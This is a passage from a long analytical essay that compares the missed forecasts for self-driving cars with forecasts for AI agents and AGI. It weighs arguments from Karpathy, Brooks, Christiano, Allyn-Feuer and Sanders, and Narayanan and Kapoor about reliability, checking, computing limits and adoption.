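Brooks argues that the term "self-driving car" has changed its meaning. It originally meant a car that needed no driver, either on board or remote, and people imagined a family car that would take its owner wherever they asked. Now it means a taxi service that feels like Uber without the driver. He expects the meaning of "humanoid robot" to change in the same way, as the surviving companies quietly aim for something easier and keep the name. The law review article *Regulating Robotaxis* (2026) similarly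 observes that "automated vehicle" has become nearly synonymous with "robotaxi".

Cost is probably part of the reason. A taxi company can afford a $100,000 car that carries 19 sets of passengers a day, but most families can't. The company can also keep its cars on streets it has mapped and call them back in bad weather, limits that a private owner wouldn't accept.

Brooks is right about the broad promises, such as Tesla's "full autonomy" and Urmson's hope that his son would never need a licence. His argument applies much less to the companies that promised taxis from the start. Ford specified a predefined area in 2016 and GM specified dense cities in 2017, so nobody had to redefine their promises to make them easier to keep.

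Waymo responds to the complaint about human help by saying that its remote staff only advise and that the car may reject their suggestions. Human Progress adds that 70 people couldn't be driving 3,000 cars. Waymo's filings in California suggest that most passengers never notice the help. They list 161,824 stops for remote assistance in the third quarter of 2026, or one every 206 miles. The average passenger ride was 4.25 miles, so if stops are as common with passengers aboard as without, about one ride in 50 includes a stop.

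That doesn't settle how much help the cars get. At California's rate, each of the 70 people on duty in February would have handled fewer than two stops an hour, so either they had a lot of spare time or they also answered many requests while the cars kept moving. According to *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a report from US Senator Markey's office, all seven companies he questioned refused to say how often their staff step in. The report also cites the school bus case in Austin, where the car followed an assistant's mistaken answer that it could have rejected. Tesla told the senator that its staff can go beyond advice and drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles an hour.

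The reply is a good one for riders, who get a trip with nobody at the wheel even if the car stops briefly once in 50 rides. It is a weaker defence of a forecaster who said in 2016 that software would soon need no help, because the software still needs it. Changing the meaning of "self-driving" from needing no help to having nobody at the wheel didn't delay anything, but it makes the measured delay shorter, because cars that meet the old definition still haven't arrived.

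### How the delay divides

Waymo's service near Phoenix is the best case for separating technology from other causes of delay. Waymo had a rich parent company and a welcoming state, yet the service opened three years after the date Brin had given. The obvious remaining explanation is that the software wasn't good enough, or that Waymo couldn't yet be confident that it was. Tesla had a similar advantage in Texas and launched even later. Technology therefore probably explains most of the wait for the first driverless taxis, and far more of it than any other cause. This judgement is fairly firm, although it depends heavily on two companies.

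The slow spread since 2020 is harder to attribute to separate causes, because technology, costs and permits all mattered and affected one another. Unreliable software led to Cruise's crash, which cost the company a year of revenue while GM kept funding it. Technology may account for about half of the slowness, but a third or three quarters would also fit the evidence.

It is even less certain how much of the error in the dates came from salesmanship. Christiano's forecast took 1.4 times as long to come true as he allowed, while GM's and Baidu's took about twice as long as they allowed. If his error is typical of honest optimists, ordinary misjudgement explains a little under half of the companies' overrun and salesmanship explains the rest. But the comparison is weak, because it rests on one person's forecast about ten cities, while the companies' promises were about a first service. The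 best evidence would be the dates that engineers at Ford and GM gave their managers in 2016 and 2017. If those dates matched the public ones, the companies misjudged the technology. If they were years later, the companies chose to announce dates that their own engineers didn't believe.

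## The case for discounting claims about AI agents

Sceptics of AI agents argue that people now setting dates for agents are relying on the same kind of evidence as the carmakers did, and have the same reasons to be hopeful about it. This argument doesn't depend on the carmakers having lied. Its strongest version has five steps.

1. A demonstration shows that software can do a task on a good day. It looks almost like the finished product, although most of the work is still to come.
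2. Most of that work goes into reliability, one nine after another, and software that succeeds 90% of the time has only its first.
3. Companies that announce dates for agents are raising money, hiring and selling, as the carmakers were, so their dates will tend to be early.
4. With cars, this combination produced dates that were wrong by a factor of about two where the event happened at all.
5. People should therefore move the dates they hear for agents later, unless someone can show which step doesn't apply.

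The argument doesn't imply that agents will never work, or even that they are decades away. In October 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, expected AI systems to be better than almost all humans at almost everything by 2026 or 2027. If he meant the end of 2027, he was allowing about 2.2 years. Multiplying that by Christiano's lateness ratio of 1.4 would move the date to late 2028, by GM's and Baidu's ratio of about 2 to early 2030, and by Tesla's 3.7 to late 2033. Some of the carmakers' promises never came true, so even 2033 isn't an upper limit. But the average delay in driverless cars isn't enough to justify expecting agents to take a decade.

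### The perfect drive

Karpathy, who helped found OpenAI before he went to Tesla, has given the fullest version of the argument. In October 2025 he told Patel that he had ridden around Palo Alto in one of Google's self-driving cars in about 2014. The car drove perfectly, and he thought the technology was very close. He said that self-driving was still nowhere near done, because he would call it done only when people no longer needed a driving licence.

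Karpathy thinks the gap between demonstration and product is this large only where failure does serious harm. An agent's mistakes in a weekend project are tolerable, but one security hole at a company that stores personal data could leak hundreds of millions of Social Security numbers. Patel compared this with human drivers, who by his figures make a mistake about every seven years. An agent that writes code all day would do seven years' worth of work much sooner, so it could be as careful as a driver and still break something important fairly often.

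Karpathy also expects agents to need their own versions of everything that surrounds a robotaxi, including insurance, legal rules and remote staff. He expects them to face an equivalent of the people who put traffic cones on Waymo's cars.

His ten-year estimate was a judgment, not a calculation from any of this. He defined an agent as something you could hire in place of an employee or an intern, and he listed what was missing, such as the ability to remember what it had been told. He thought the problems were solvable but difficult, and when he averaged it all out, "it just feels like a decade to me". He was relying on about 15 years of watching AI predictions fail, including predictions about driving.

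Another was a project he worked on at OpenAI in the 2010s, an agent that operated web pages with a mouse and keyboard. It learned by trial and error, but it earned rewards so rarely that it had almost nothing to learn from. He now thinks the project was far too early, because such agents have to be built on top of a language model. This is better evidence for discounting claims about agents than the ride in Palo Alto, because it concerns agents directly.

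Timothy B. Lee, a journalist, came to a similar view after being too hopeful about cars. He began covering them more thoroughly in 2017 because he believed they would soon be a big business, and Waymo's large minivan order the following year excited him. In January 2025, he compared the mood in the AI industry with that of the self-driving industry in 2018 (Lee 2025, *What if AI timelines are too aggressive?*). A similar mood is weak evidence that the two technologies will develop alike, and the optimism of 2018 wasn't entirely wrong. Waymo opened its driverless service near Phoenix to the public two years later, though Lee had overestimated how quickly the business would grow.

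### Who gains from an early date

When asked about the AI industry's spending, Karpathy said that much of the talk of very fast progress was "honestly just fundraising", and that some of it came from people who turn attention into money. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells AI chips, called 2025 the year of AI agents. In April 2026, a partner at the investment firm Sequoia Capital said the same of 2026, at an event described in the firm's *AI Ascent 2026* (2026).

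This resembles Musk's habit of postponing his date each year, but it's harder to score because a "year of agents" isn't a specific event that could fail to happen on time. Huang could say he meant the year in which many people first used agents.

The third step also applies only to people with something to sell. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027, while the researcher Ege Erdil has a median of 2040 for full automation. Kokotajlo doesn't need to announce a product, so a sceptic has to find an error in his reasoning rather than point to his motives. The two are also closer than those years suggest, since Kokotajlo gives a better than even chance that AI will surpass every human expert before 2029 through rapid, self-reinforcing improvement, and Erdil gives about 20%.

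Karpathy's incentives have changed since the interview. In May 2026 he joined Anthropic, where he will build a team that uses its model, Claude, to speed up research on training new models, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Hires OpenAI Co-Founder Andrej Karpathy in Major Talent Win* (2026). By his own argument, people should discount what he has said since joining more heavily than what he said before.

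### Karpathy's change of mind

His biggest change of mind came before he took that job. In October 2025 he said agents "just don't work". According to The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"*, he was writing about 80% of his code by hand in November and leaving 20% to agents. In December the split reversed. He called it the biggest change to how he works in roughly two decades of programming.

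In February 2026, Andrej Karpathy said an agent had built a video analysis dashboard in 30 minutes from plain English instructions, a job that would have taken him a weekend three months earlier (The Decoder, *Andrej Karpathy says programming is "unrecognizable" now that AI agents actually work*). By March, by his own account, he had not written a line of code in months (Ma, 2026, *OpenAI cofounder says he hasn’t written a line of code in months*).

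This was a little less than the complete reversal The Decoder called it. In October he was already using coding agents every day and found them extremely impressive, but he thought they didn't work as replacements for employees. By January he had moved from writing code himself to supervising agents, much as a driver supervises a partly automated car. He still advised anyone with important code to watch the agents "like a hawk", because they make wrong assumptions, build on them and don't ask when they are confused.

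Still, the speed of the change counts against the sceptics. Anyone who took "decade of agents" to mean slow, steady improvement would not have expected Karpathy to hand over most of his coding to agents within about two months. The speed also weakens Lee's comparison. Within a year of his article, agents were doing most of the coding for at least one of the field's best-known engineers, whereas two years after the excitement of 2018, self-driving cars had one small public service in a suburb.

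A sceptic could reply that coding agents are more like driver assistance than like robotaxis. Driver assistance also spread quickly, because a person was there to catch the mistakes. If so, Karpathy's switch to agents is weak evidence of how soon they can work alone, and most of the nines of reliability are still to come. This is a good reply, but a sceptic who makes it concedes a lot, since supervised agents are evidently very useful.

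By April 2026 Karpathy was distinguishing tasks by whether a computer can check the result, according to The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions*. Developers can train a model efficiently on checkable tasks by rewarding correct answers. So progress has been fastest in programming and mathematics, and slower in writing or consulting, where success is hard to measure cleanly.

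In October 2026, Karpathy, then an Anthropic employee, estimated that about 5,000 people had access to unreleased systems that could do years of work in weeks, as Business Today's *Only 5,000 people have access to AI agents* reported. He estimated that another 20 million or so used the best available models for programming and mathematics. Most professionals, he wrote, still saw "only a modest uplift". He meant the numbers as rough illustrations, as ilSoftware.it's *Karpathy avverte* points out. He also worried that thousands of agents working together produce more than people can review.

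Karpathy no longer claims that agents don't work, at least for code, but he still says people need to check them. He doesn't give a new date in these later statements for an agent that could do an employee's whole job, so it's unclear whether he still expects that to take until about 2035.

### Driving as a minimum

Brooks made a different argument in *AGI Has Been Delayed* in 2019. He argued that an artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with human-level abilities, should be able to drive at least as well as a person. Driving needs only some of those abilities, so AGI can't arrive before a car that drives itself anywhere. Brooks cited Urmson's estimate that driverless cars would take 30 to 50 years, and concluded that AGI was at least that far away.

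He used this against a conference survey from 2018 in which 37% of respondents expected human-level AI within five to ten years. He also called a group of 18 experts wildly optimistic, although their average date was 2099. That doesn't follow from Urmson's figure, which gives a minimum of 2049 to 2069. It follows only if driving is a very low bar for AGI, which Brooks believes but didn't show. (He was one of the 18. He had answered 2200 and wished he had said 2300.)

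The first part of the argument is sound. If any AGI could drive, then AGI can't come before software that can drive. But this establishes only their order. Strong evidence that AGI was close would be a reason to expect self-driving cars sooner, just as slow progress on those cars is a reason to expect AGI later.

Urmson's figure is also the wrong one to use, because it was his estimate of when driverless cars would be everywhere, and he expected the first of them much sooner. When a reader pointed this out, Brooks replied that the early services would not be level 5. He was right, but the time it takes to replace a country's cars is weak evidence of when software will first be able to drive anywhere. Brooks later conceded that San Francisco seemed to have driverless taxis, but this doesn't affect the argument, because those taxis work only in a limited area.

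Two other sceptics, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), wrote *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* for a contest run by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. They defined transformative AGI as, roughly, AI that can do nearly all valuable tasks at or below the cost of a human. They listed the steps it would require in software, hardware and society, and estimated the chance of each, given that the earlier ones had succeeded. Their estimates ranged from 16% to 95%, and multiplying them gave an overall probability of 0.4%.

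Multiplying the probabilities of many uncertain steps quickly gives a small number. Ten steps at 57% each come to about 0.4%, and ten at 75% come to about 6%. Slightly low estimates at every step can therefore greatly lower the result, and they are easy to make when each step assumes success in all the earlier ones. The 0.4% estimate also applies to a very high bar. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected "stunning advancements" in AI by 2043 anyway, so their estimate is no reason to doubt that agents will soon be useful.

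They cited the difficulty of driving as evidence that AI software wasn't good enough. A critic argued that this conflicted with their view that matching a human brain would probably take more than 10^17 calculations a second. If driving uses a tenth of the brain, a car would need about 10^16, and the cars of the time had closer to 10^14. On those figures the cars would have failed however good their software was, so their failure couldn't be evidence about the software.

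Sanders called this an excellent argument but was reluctant to change his estimate. He answered that the cars were still far worse than people at learning to drive, coping with snow and crowded car parks, and following a firefighter's hand signals. Waymo's crash record has since strengthened the argument. Unless its cars now have vastly more computing power, driving safely in a limited area needs much less of it than Allyn-Feuer and Sanders assumed.

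Sanders deserves credit for his own record on self-driving cars. In 2018 he gave a 90% chance that nobody would be able to buy one by 2025, and a 90% chance that self-driving taxis would come years before private self-driving cars. In 2023 he also said how progress in robotaxis would affect his AGI forecast. If they still struggled with rare situations in 2030, he would expect AGI later. If they were common across America but rare elsewhere, he would keep his forecast, and if they could quickly learn to drive in any new country, he would expect AGI much sooner. By late 2026 robotaxis seemed to be heading for the middle case.

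In late 2025 another sceptic went further and argued that driving was still unsolved, so AGI couldn't be imminent. Waymo had only about 2,000 cars, a small fraction of what its suppliers had been ready to build. Apple had given up its car project, and several start-ups had closed. Tesla had far more driving data than anyone else and had still failed, which suggested that more data would not help. That last point now looks wrong. Waymo's fleet doubled in the next 14 months or so, and Tesla's driverless service, by the company's own figures, grew quickly in late 2026. Driving is still unsolved only if solving it means level 5.

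### One example, chosen after the fact

People remember driverless cars because they were late, and someone who started from a different technology could reach the opposite conclusion. One of Brooks's readers did so in 2019, noting that in 2014 AI experts had thought a program that could win at the board game Go was at least ten years away. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in 2016. Brooks replied that the example was irrelevant. It was irrelevant to his own argument, which used driving as a minimum, but it matters a lot to the five-step argument, which treats driving as a typical case.

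Forecasts about other technologies have also been too optimistic. In 1955 the physicist Homi Bhabha predicted controlled fusion energy within two decades, but no fusion power station exists yet. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists the prediction that AI would make radiologists obsolete as a miss. Of the five AI predictions it had settled by August 2026, four had failed. However, it covers the most publicized predictions, which are probably less accurate than most.

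Some technologies and projects have arrived earlier than forecast. Ernest Rutherford, who discovered the atomic nucleus, dismissed the idea of getting useful power from atoms as "moonshine" in 1933, and the first nuclear reactor ran nine years later. The Human Genome Project was due to finish in 2005 and finished in 2003.

The ease of checking the work may explain some of these cases, but not all. A Go program can play itself millions of times, and the winner is always clear, whereas a mistake by a car or a radiologist can injure someone. But the reactor was physical and dangerous, and it came early. Anyone can also find a pattern in half a dozen cases once the results are known. This one would fit Karpathy's later view. If it held, it would justify a large discount for agents that work unsupervised on jobs where mistakes are serious and hard to spot, and a small one for agents that write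 code with good tests.

This objection weakens the step about incentives less than the others, because that step concerns the speaker rather than the technology. Rutherford and the Go experts, who were too pessimistic, had nothing to sell, while overoptimistic forecasts came from carmakers with a great deal to sell and from Bhabha, who ran India's atomic energy programme. The genome project is the exception, because its leaders needed public money but still finished ahead of the date they set.

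## The case that driving is a poor guide to AI agents

The sceptics' argument works only if driving is a typical task for a machine, or easier than the work they doubt agents can do. When Christiano conceded his bets in July 2023, he accepted that sceptics deserve more weight than he had given them. But he thought many people were learning too much from one example, because driving differs from office work in ways that may make it unusually hard to automate.

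### Is driving easy?

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders called self-driving "child's play" compared with AGI. Baby animals and insects cross unfamiliar ground without hitting things, and people have trained apes, rats and goldfish to drive in a rudimentary way. On this view, if machines struggle with something a goldfish can learn, they will struggle much more with engineering.

The roboticist Hans Moravec had an answer to this in 1988. He wrote that it was comparatively easy to make computers play draughts or take intelligence tests as well as an adult, but "difficult or impossible" to give them a one-year-old's skills in perception and movement. This is now called Moravec's paradox. His explanation was that evolution has been improving animals' senses and movement for about a billion years, while abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old. He thought reasoning seems hard to us because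 we are still bad at it. If he was right, the goldfish's abilities come from its long evolution and are very weak evidence of how easy driving is for a machine.

Christiano drew the same conclusion about cars. People evolved to be very good at seeing the world and reacting quickly, so driving could easily be as hard for a machine as engineering or science, or harder. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's other examples of slow progress were walking, simulating a worm with 302 neurons, and radiology. These also mostly involve perception and movement, so they are weak evidence about agents that work at a computer.

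Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, gives the idea a firmer basis. The human genome holds less than a gigabyte of information, while the connections in a brain would take up about 100,000 gigabytes. Genes therefore can't store skills, and evolution can only have improved the brain's design and the way it learns. Erdil expects machines to lag most where evolution had a long time and a strong reason to make these improvements. As a rough test, he suggests looking at how far the best people outperform the average person after the same training. The gap is large in mathematics and small in walking, so he expects machines to take over mathematics sooner. He predicts that AI will automate software engineering and the abstract parts of research before the work of plumbers, mechanics and surgeons.

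Karpathy's switch to coding agents a year later fits that prediction. Driving fits it less well, because Waymo was carrying the public in driverless cars in 2020, when no AI agent could do an engineer's job even under limited conditions. The industry had spent enormous sums on driving by then, which may partly explain why driving came first.

AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* objects that nobody has tested the paradox. It argues that the paradox looks true because AI researchers ignore tasks that are easy for both people and machines, such as noughts and crosses, and tasks that are hard for both, such as predicting share prices. Computer vision was a standard example of a task that is hard for machines until deep learning made it much easier in about 2012. Nobody could therefore have used the paradox to predict which problem would be solved next.

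This is a good objection to Erdil's forecast, but Christiano's argument depends on a much weaker claim. *Moravec's Paradox Comes From The Availability Heuristic* states that claim well: the difficulty of a task for people and its difficulty for computers are "just not particularly aligned at all". If so, nobody can infer from the trouble with cars that machines will have even more trouble with engineering, or that engineering will be easy.

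### Work that allows a second look

Christiano also argued that driving demands an unusual kind of reliability. Most minutes at the wheel are easy, and the most important thing is to avoid mistakes in the rare hard moments. In his view, most jobs aren't like that. Software engineers write tests and think carefully about their code, rather than making a long run of snap decisions with no chance to check them.

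A simple calculation shows how much checking can be worth. Suppose an agent gets a task wrong with probability p, a test catches a share c of its mistakes without rejecting any good work, and the agent tries again whenever it fails the test. Then

share of accepted work that is wrong = p(1 − c) / (1 − pc)

If an agent is wrong 10% of the time and a test catches nine in ten of its mistakes, about 1.1% of the accepted work is wrong. The test raises the reliability of the accepted work from 90% to almost 99% without improving the agent. A car that misjudges a gap in traffic can't throw away the attempt and start again. Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs Waymo's onboard software, said in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that in the physical world there is no "refresh" and "you have to deal with the consequences".

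Karpathy answered this kind of argument by saying that production software can be as unforgiving as driving. He told Patel that software engineering might even be much harder, because driving is only one of thousands of things people do and general software has more "surface area". But a serious mistake is less likely to reach customers if there is time to look for it. His reply is stronger where checks are poor. If one model writes both the code and the tests, the same misunderstanding can get into both. A test that catches only half of the mistakes would leave 5.3% of the accepted work wrong.

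Allyn-Feuer and Sanders raise the harder problem that machines also need checks to learn. AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess and Go, played 44 million games in nine hours, while Waymo had to run fleets of cars for years to get its results. They say many important jobs have the same slow and expensive feedback. A reader of Christiano's post gave the example of a lawyer who argues one jury case every six months, with verdicts that depend on the judge, the jurors and much else. Another reader thought a model could learn from past cases and simulated juries instead.

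Christiano's argument is strongest for software and much weaker for work whose results come late or don't show what went wrong. He also conceded that the gap between "pretty good" and "actually good enough" is much bigger than academic benchmarks suggest, and that this probably applies throughout machine learning.

### The computer in the car

A self-driving car's model has to run on a computer that the car carries and powers, and it has to answer in a fraction of a second, which limits its size. A company can make a model in a data centre bigger for as long as it can pay for the chips, so if that limit held cars back, it need not hold back agents.

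Readers of Christiano's post tried to work out how tight the limit is. One cited 36 watts for Tesla's self-driving chip and assumed a 55 kilowatt-hour battery that lasts ten hours at an average of 30 miles an hour. The chip would then use 0.36 kilowatt-hours, or about 0.7% of the battery. As he said, ten times the computing at the same efficiency would cut the car's range by about 6%. A hundred times the computing would cut it by about 39%, which is serious but not quite the crippling loss he expected. The loss would be smaller at higher speeds, because the computer would run for less time per mile.

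Power therefore doesn't rule out a much bigger computer, and cost may be the tighter limit. The same reader guessed that a chip cost $5,000. If so, ten times the computing would add $45,000 to the price of a car.

Tesla has since provided much better evidence. In April 2026 Musk said that Hardware 3, the computer Tesla fitted from 2019 to early 2023, "simply does not have the capability" for unsupervised driving, according to Quartz (2026). He said about 4 million cars would need new computers and cameras. The next version can fetch data from memory eight times as fast. Tesla had told buyers that the older cars had all the hardware they needed, and Electrek (2026) reports that Tesla is already revising the replacement. Some of Tesla's delay therefore came from the cars' hardware, and software work alone could not have removed it.

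Waymo's reply, in effect, is that a car with a small computer can still drive well. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes distillation, in which engineers train a large "teacher" model and then use it to train a smaller "student" that runs in the car. Waymo (2026) says this lets its cars benefit from the same scaling laws as language models, which improve regularly with more data and computing. *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025), a report by Waymo researchers, found that a small model can match a larger one by generating many possible outcomes and grouping them, but only up to a point, after which the larger model makes better use of the computing.

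Using a larger model didn't solve every problem either. Waymo built a research model called EMMA on Google's Gemini, and Waymo's researchers found that EMMA had poor spatial reasoning and needed a lot of computing power, according to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*. A more powerful computer in the car would help meet the computing demand but wouldn't necessarily improve the reasoning.

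Estimates of how much computing driving requires don't settle whether self-driving cars had too little. The critic of Allyn-Feuer and Sanders who said the cars had far too little used the pair's own high estimate for the brain, 10^20 to 10^21 calculations a second. Erdil's estimate is only 10^14 to 10^16. On his figures, the cars had roughly enough computing and software was their main problem, so their delay would be more relevant to agents. Tesla's admission about Hardware 3 is much better evidence for the hardware argument than any comparison with brains.

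### Copying software

Once an agent works, its owner can run another copy for far less than it costs to build another car. Patel put this to Karpathy, who agreed that "bits are a million times easier than anything that touches the physical world". Waymo took six years to get from its first public driverless service to about 4,000 cars, while an AI company could start 4,000 copies of an agent as soon as it had the chips to run them.

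Patel also suggested that self-driving developers spent much of their time giving cars basic perception and common sense, which AI models now get from their general training. If so, moving an agent into a new kind of work would be like taking one of today's robotaxis to a new city, which is hard but doesn't take ten years. Karpathy wasn't sure how much of this models get from general training, since they still make many mistakes and have many gaps.

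Karpathy had used the same comparison for nearly the opposite purpose in 2024, in a post reproduced in *Karpathy wrote an interesting blog*. Waymo has to map the streets of each new city and adjust its software to local rules. Karpathy expected that agents would likewise do many jobs on their own only in some settings, and that extending them to others would take work each time. Whether he is right depends on who does that work. If each company has to hire people to fit an agent to its own systems, agents will spread company by company, much as Waymo spreads city by city, but they will spread much faster if the agent can do most of the fitting itself.

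Tesla is a useful warning because it also had the advantage of cheap copying. It could have sent robotaxi software to customers' existing cars almost for free, but the software wasn't ready. Cheap copying shortens the time between the first agent that works without supervision and its widespread use, but it doesn't make that first agent arrive any sooner.

### Agents that improve agents

Self-driving cars helped improve their own software only by collecting more data as more of them were deployed, and the software couldn't design its successor. AI agents may be able to do some of that design work, since writing code and running experiments are a large part of AI research. If they speed up the research, a forecast for agents based on the delay in self-driving cars, where people did the research at human speed, would be too long.

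The size of the effect depends on how much of the work agents can take over. If they did a share f of the research instantly, and people did the rest as before, research would run 1/(1 − f) times as fast, a relationship known in computing as Amdahl's law. Ten years of research would take five years if agents did half of the work, and one year if they did nine tenths. Even very fast agents would therefore help only modestly if people still had to choose the experiments and wait for large training runs to finish.

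Patel argued that earlier inventions made workers more productive, but an AI that could replace a person would itself be labour, so billions of them would be like adding billions of people to the economy. He pointed out that economic growth had risen from about 0.2% to 2% a year with the Industrial Revolution, without any single decisive invention.

Karpathy expected no such change. He called self-improvement "business as usual" because engineers have long used search engines, code editors and autocomplete to build the next generation of tools. He had looked for AI in the figures for economic growth and couldn't find it. He also cited driving, where computers have begun to do human labour without a visible jump in growth.

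Growth figures can't settle forecasts about agents, though. AI research is such a tiny part of the economy that it could run at twice its old speed for years before national statistics showed any change. But people can expect AI to be good at research without expecting rapid, self-reinforcing progress beyond human experts. Erdil put the abstract parts of AI research among the first tasks to be automated, yet he thinks such progress is unlikely before 2029.

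### What the people doing the work believed

In 2016, the people Christiano knew who worked on self-driving cars thought his odds for the technology were far too high. In 2023, the AGI researchers he most respected thought his odds for transformative AI, about 30% by July 2033, were too low. He defined transformative AI as systems with as much economic impact as cheap simulations of any human expert. He saw the wider machine-learning community, public intellectuals and investors as about equally sceptical in both cases, so the difference was in the opinions of the people building the technology. He had also spent thousands of hours on AI, far more than on cars.

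The first group had three people, and Christiano chose the second partly by whose judgment he trusted, so his own views may have affected the choice. People who expect AGI soon are also more likely to work on it. But that can't be the whole explanation, because people who expected self-driving cars soon should also have been more likely to work on them, and the engineers he asked were still doubtful. The late dates from Underwood's panel suggest that those three engineers weren't unusual.

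One reader of Christiano's post, who said he had worked on self-driving car software for several years, was much more optimistic about AI than Christiano. He gave a 90% chance that by July 2033, AI systems and the robots they control would produce more than they use up, which he thought was an easier milestone. Another reader thought Christiano might be overcorrecting, too optimistic as a beginner and now too cautious as an expert.

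Christiano said the cars had tempered his AI timelines, but not enough to take him below 30% for 2033. He gave no earlier figure, so the size of the change is unknown, but he described the general shift towards scepticism as small. A small shift can be reasonable, because a missed date is much stronger evidence against a confident forecaster than against someone who gave odds a little better than even. Suppose that in 2016 someone trusted two ways of reasoning equally, one that gave ten cities by 2023 a 60% chance, as Christiano did, and one that gave them 10%. The miss was 2.25 times as likely under the sceptical method (0.9 against 0.4), so that method should now get about 69% of the person's trust, up from 50%. If the optimistic method had given a 95% chance, the sceptical one should get about 95% of the trust.

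### Stating a probability for cars too

The critic of Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also asked how likely they thought it was that software would drive as well as a tourist in a randomly chosen American city, and how that forecast was linked to their forecast for AGI. If they thought it fairly likely within ten years, it was odd to use driving as evidence that AGI was very unlikely within twenty. If they thought it very unlikely, other people could watch what happened to the cars and judge their AGI forecast accordingly. The critic himself put the chance of such software within ten years at perhaps 80%.

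Sanders replied that the tourist was almost certainly better in 2023, and gave the tourist a 75% chance of still being better in 2030. That leaves a 25% chance that a car matches the tourist by then, which limits how much driving can count in his argument. He and Allyn-Feuer gave a 60% chance that someone would invent the algorithms for transformative AGI by 2043. Suppose the link were as strong as possible, so that a car matching the tourist by 2030 made that invention certain. For the overall chance to stay at 60%, the chance if no car matched the tourist would have to be (0.60 − 0.25)/0.75, or about 47%. So if cars fall short in 2030, he should lower his 60% to no less than about 47%, and the change would be smaller if the link were weaker.

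By his own numbers, continued trouble with cars is only modest evidence against AGI. The 0.4% comes mainly from the other steps, such as the cost of computing and the chance of war.

In his post, Christiano did give odds for both cars and AI, but he too didn't say how far another missed date for cars would have lowered his 30% for AI.

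## The case that capability comes first and wide use follows slowly

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI methods may keep improving quickly, but that a method changes the economy only after people have turned it into products and reorganised their work around them, which takes decades. Sceptics and optimists about AI agents mostly argue over when the software will be able to do the work, a question Narayanan and Kapoor think matters less than both sides suppose. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, so "normal" doesn't mean minor.

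If this view is right, the missed dates for driverless cars mainly show how long a working system can take to come into wide use.

### Four stages

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish four stages: inventing a method, making products, deciding to use them, and the wider changes that follow in firms, laws and habits. In slides on the same argument, Narayanan gives an example and a measure for each stage. The last column of the table below adds a counterpart from driving.

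| Stage | Example in AI | Measure | Counterpart in driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method | Language models | Benchmarks | A faultless demonstration drive |
| Product | An AI code editor | Trials of how much it helps professionals | A taxi the public can ride with nobody at the wheel |
| Early adoption | People making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Riders in one city after another |
| Reorganised life and work | Extreme personalisation | Economic statistics | Households giving up their cars |

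The old promises about cars belong in different rows of the table. Ford and GM promised a product. Lyft's co-founder made a forecast that belongs in the last row, and also expected private car ownership to all but disappear from major cities. Someone could have predicted the right year for Waymo's first public service and still been wrong by decades about car ownership.

Products come slowly when software has to learn from real experience and mistakes can do serious harm. AlphaZero improved by playing itself for a few hours. Self-driving software also improved through use, because better software could drive in harder conditions and so collect better data. But Narayanan and Kapoor say this took "over two decades", since safety limited how far each round could go beyond the last. They don't say when the two decades began. Google took 11 years from the start of its project to a public driverless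 service. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI products to need similar rounds of learning in each industry, and sometimes in each company, because much of an organisation's knowledge isn't written down and firms are reluctant to share sensitive data.

The slow stage for electricity was reorganising factories to use it. Nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, electric power had still not shown up in productivity figures. Factory owners gained little until they redesigned whole factories around the production line and changed how they hired and trained people.

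### The gaps in driving

Self-driving cars are a better example of slow product development than of slow adoption. Members of the public could not ride in a driverless taxi until October 2020, and most of the delay before then was probably technical.

| Step | Date | Years since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| Google starts its project | 2009 | |
| Driverless rides open to the public near Phoenix | October 2020 | About 11 |
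| Waymo is in ten metropolitan areas, some by invitation only | February 2026 | 5.3 |
| Robotaxis provide about one US trip in 10,000 | Late 2026 | About 0.8 |

The last row is a rough calculation. Waymo was giving perhaps 600,000 rides a week, or 86,000 a day, in the autumn of 2026. If Americans make two or three trips a day each, they make between 700 million and a billion trips a day in total. Waymo's share of miles is similar. Kalra and Paddock's death figures imply that Americans drove about 3 trillion miles in 2013, and Waymo is driving about 200 million a year, or one mile in 15,000. Uber carries more passengers worldwide in an hour than Waymo does in a week, according to figures in Liberal.gr's *Waymo*.

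Robotaxis would have to provide a thousand times as many rides to reach a tenth of American trips. Waymo's rides grew tenfold in the 22 months to March 2026, and at that pace the thousandfold increase would take five and a half years. But its rides in California in September 2026 were only 50% higher than a year earlier, according to Hubbard, and at 50% a year the increase would take 17 years. California is Waymo's most mature market, so new cities may keep the national rate higher. Robotaxis would reach a tenth of trips in about 2032 at the faster rate and about 2043 at the slower one, and we can't tell from the driving record which rate is right.

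The slow part of expanding robotaxi service has been supplying cars that can drive safely in each place. Riders don't seem to be the main obstacle, since they need no training and, as Compton reported, tens of thousands had signed up before Waymo opened in Denver, San Diego and Tampa. The situation with AI is closer to the reverse. A company can give a new model to hundreds of millions of people in a day, but working out what to do with it is slow. So the six years since Phoenix aren't a good estimate of how long AI agents will take to spread.

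Narayanan and Kapoor also think safety caused much of the difference in success between self-driving companies, which would give companies a reason to deploy slowly. Waymo deployed cautiously and leads on safety, while Cruise and Uber's self-driving unit were less careful and no longer operate. But the comparison covers only four companies, including Tesla, which is too few to establish that safety made the difference, and GM closed Cruise partly for financial reasons.

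### Amara's law

Roy Amara, who ran the Institute for the Future, a Californian research group, is remembered for saying that people overestimate a technology's effect in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. People often apply this remark, known as Amara's law, to driverless cars, usually to suggest that they will eventually succeed.

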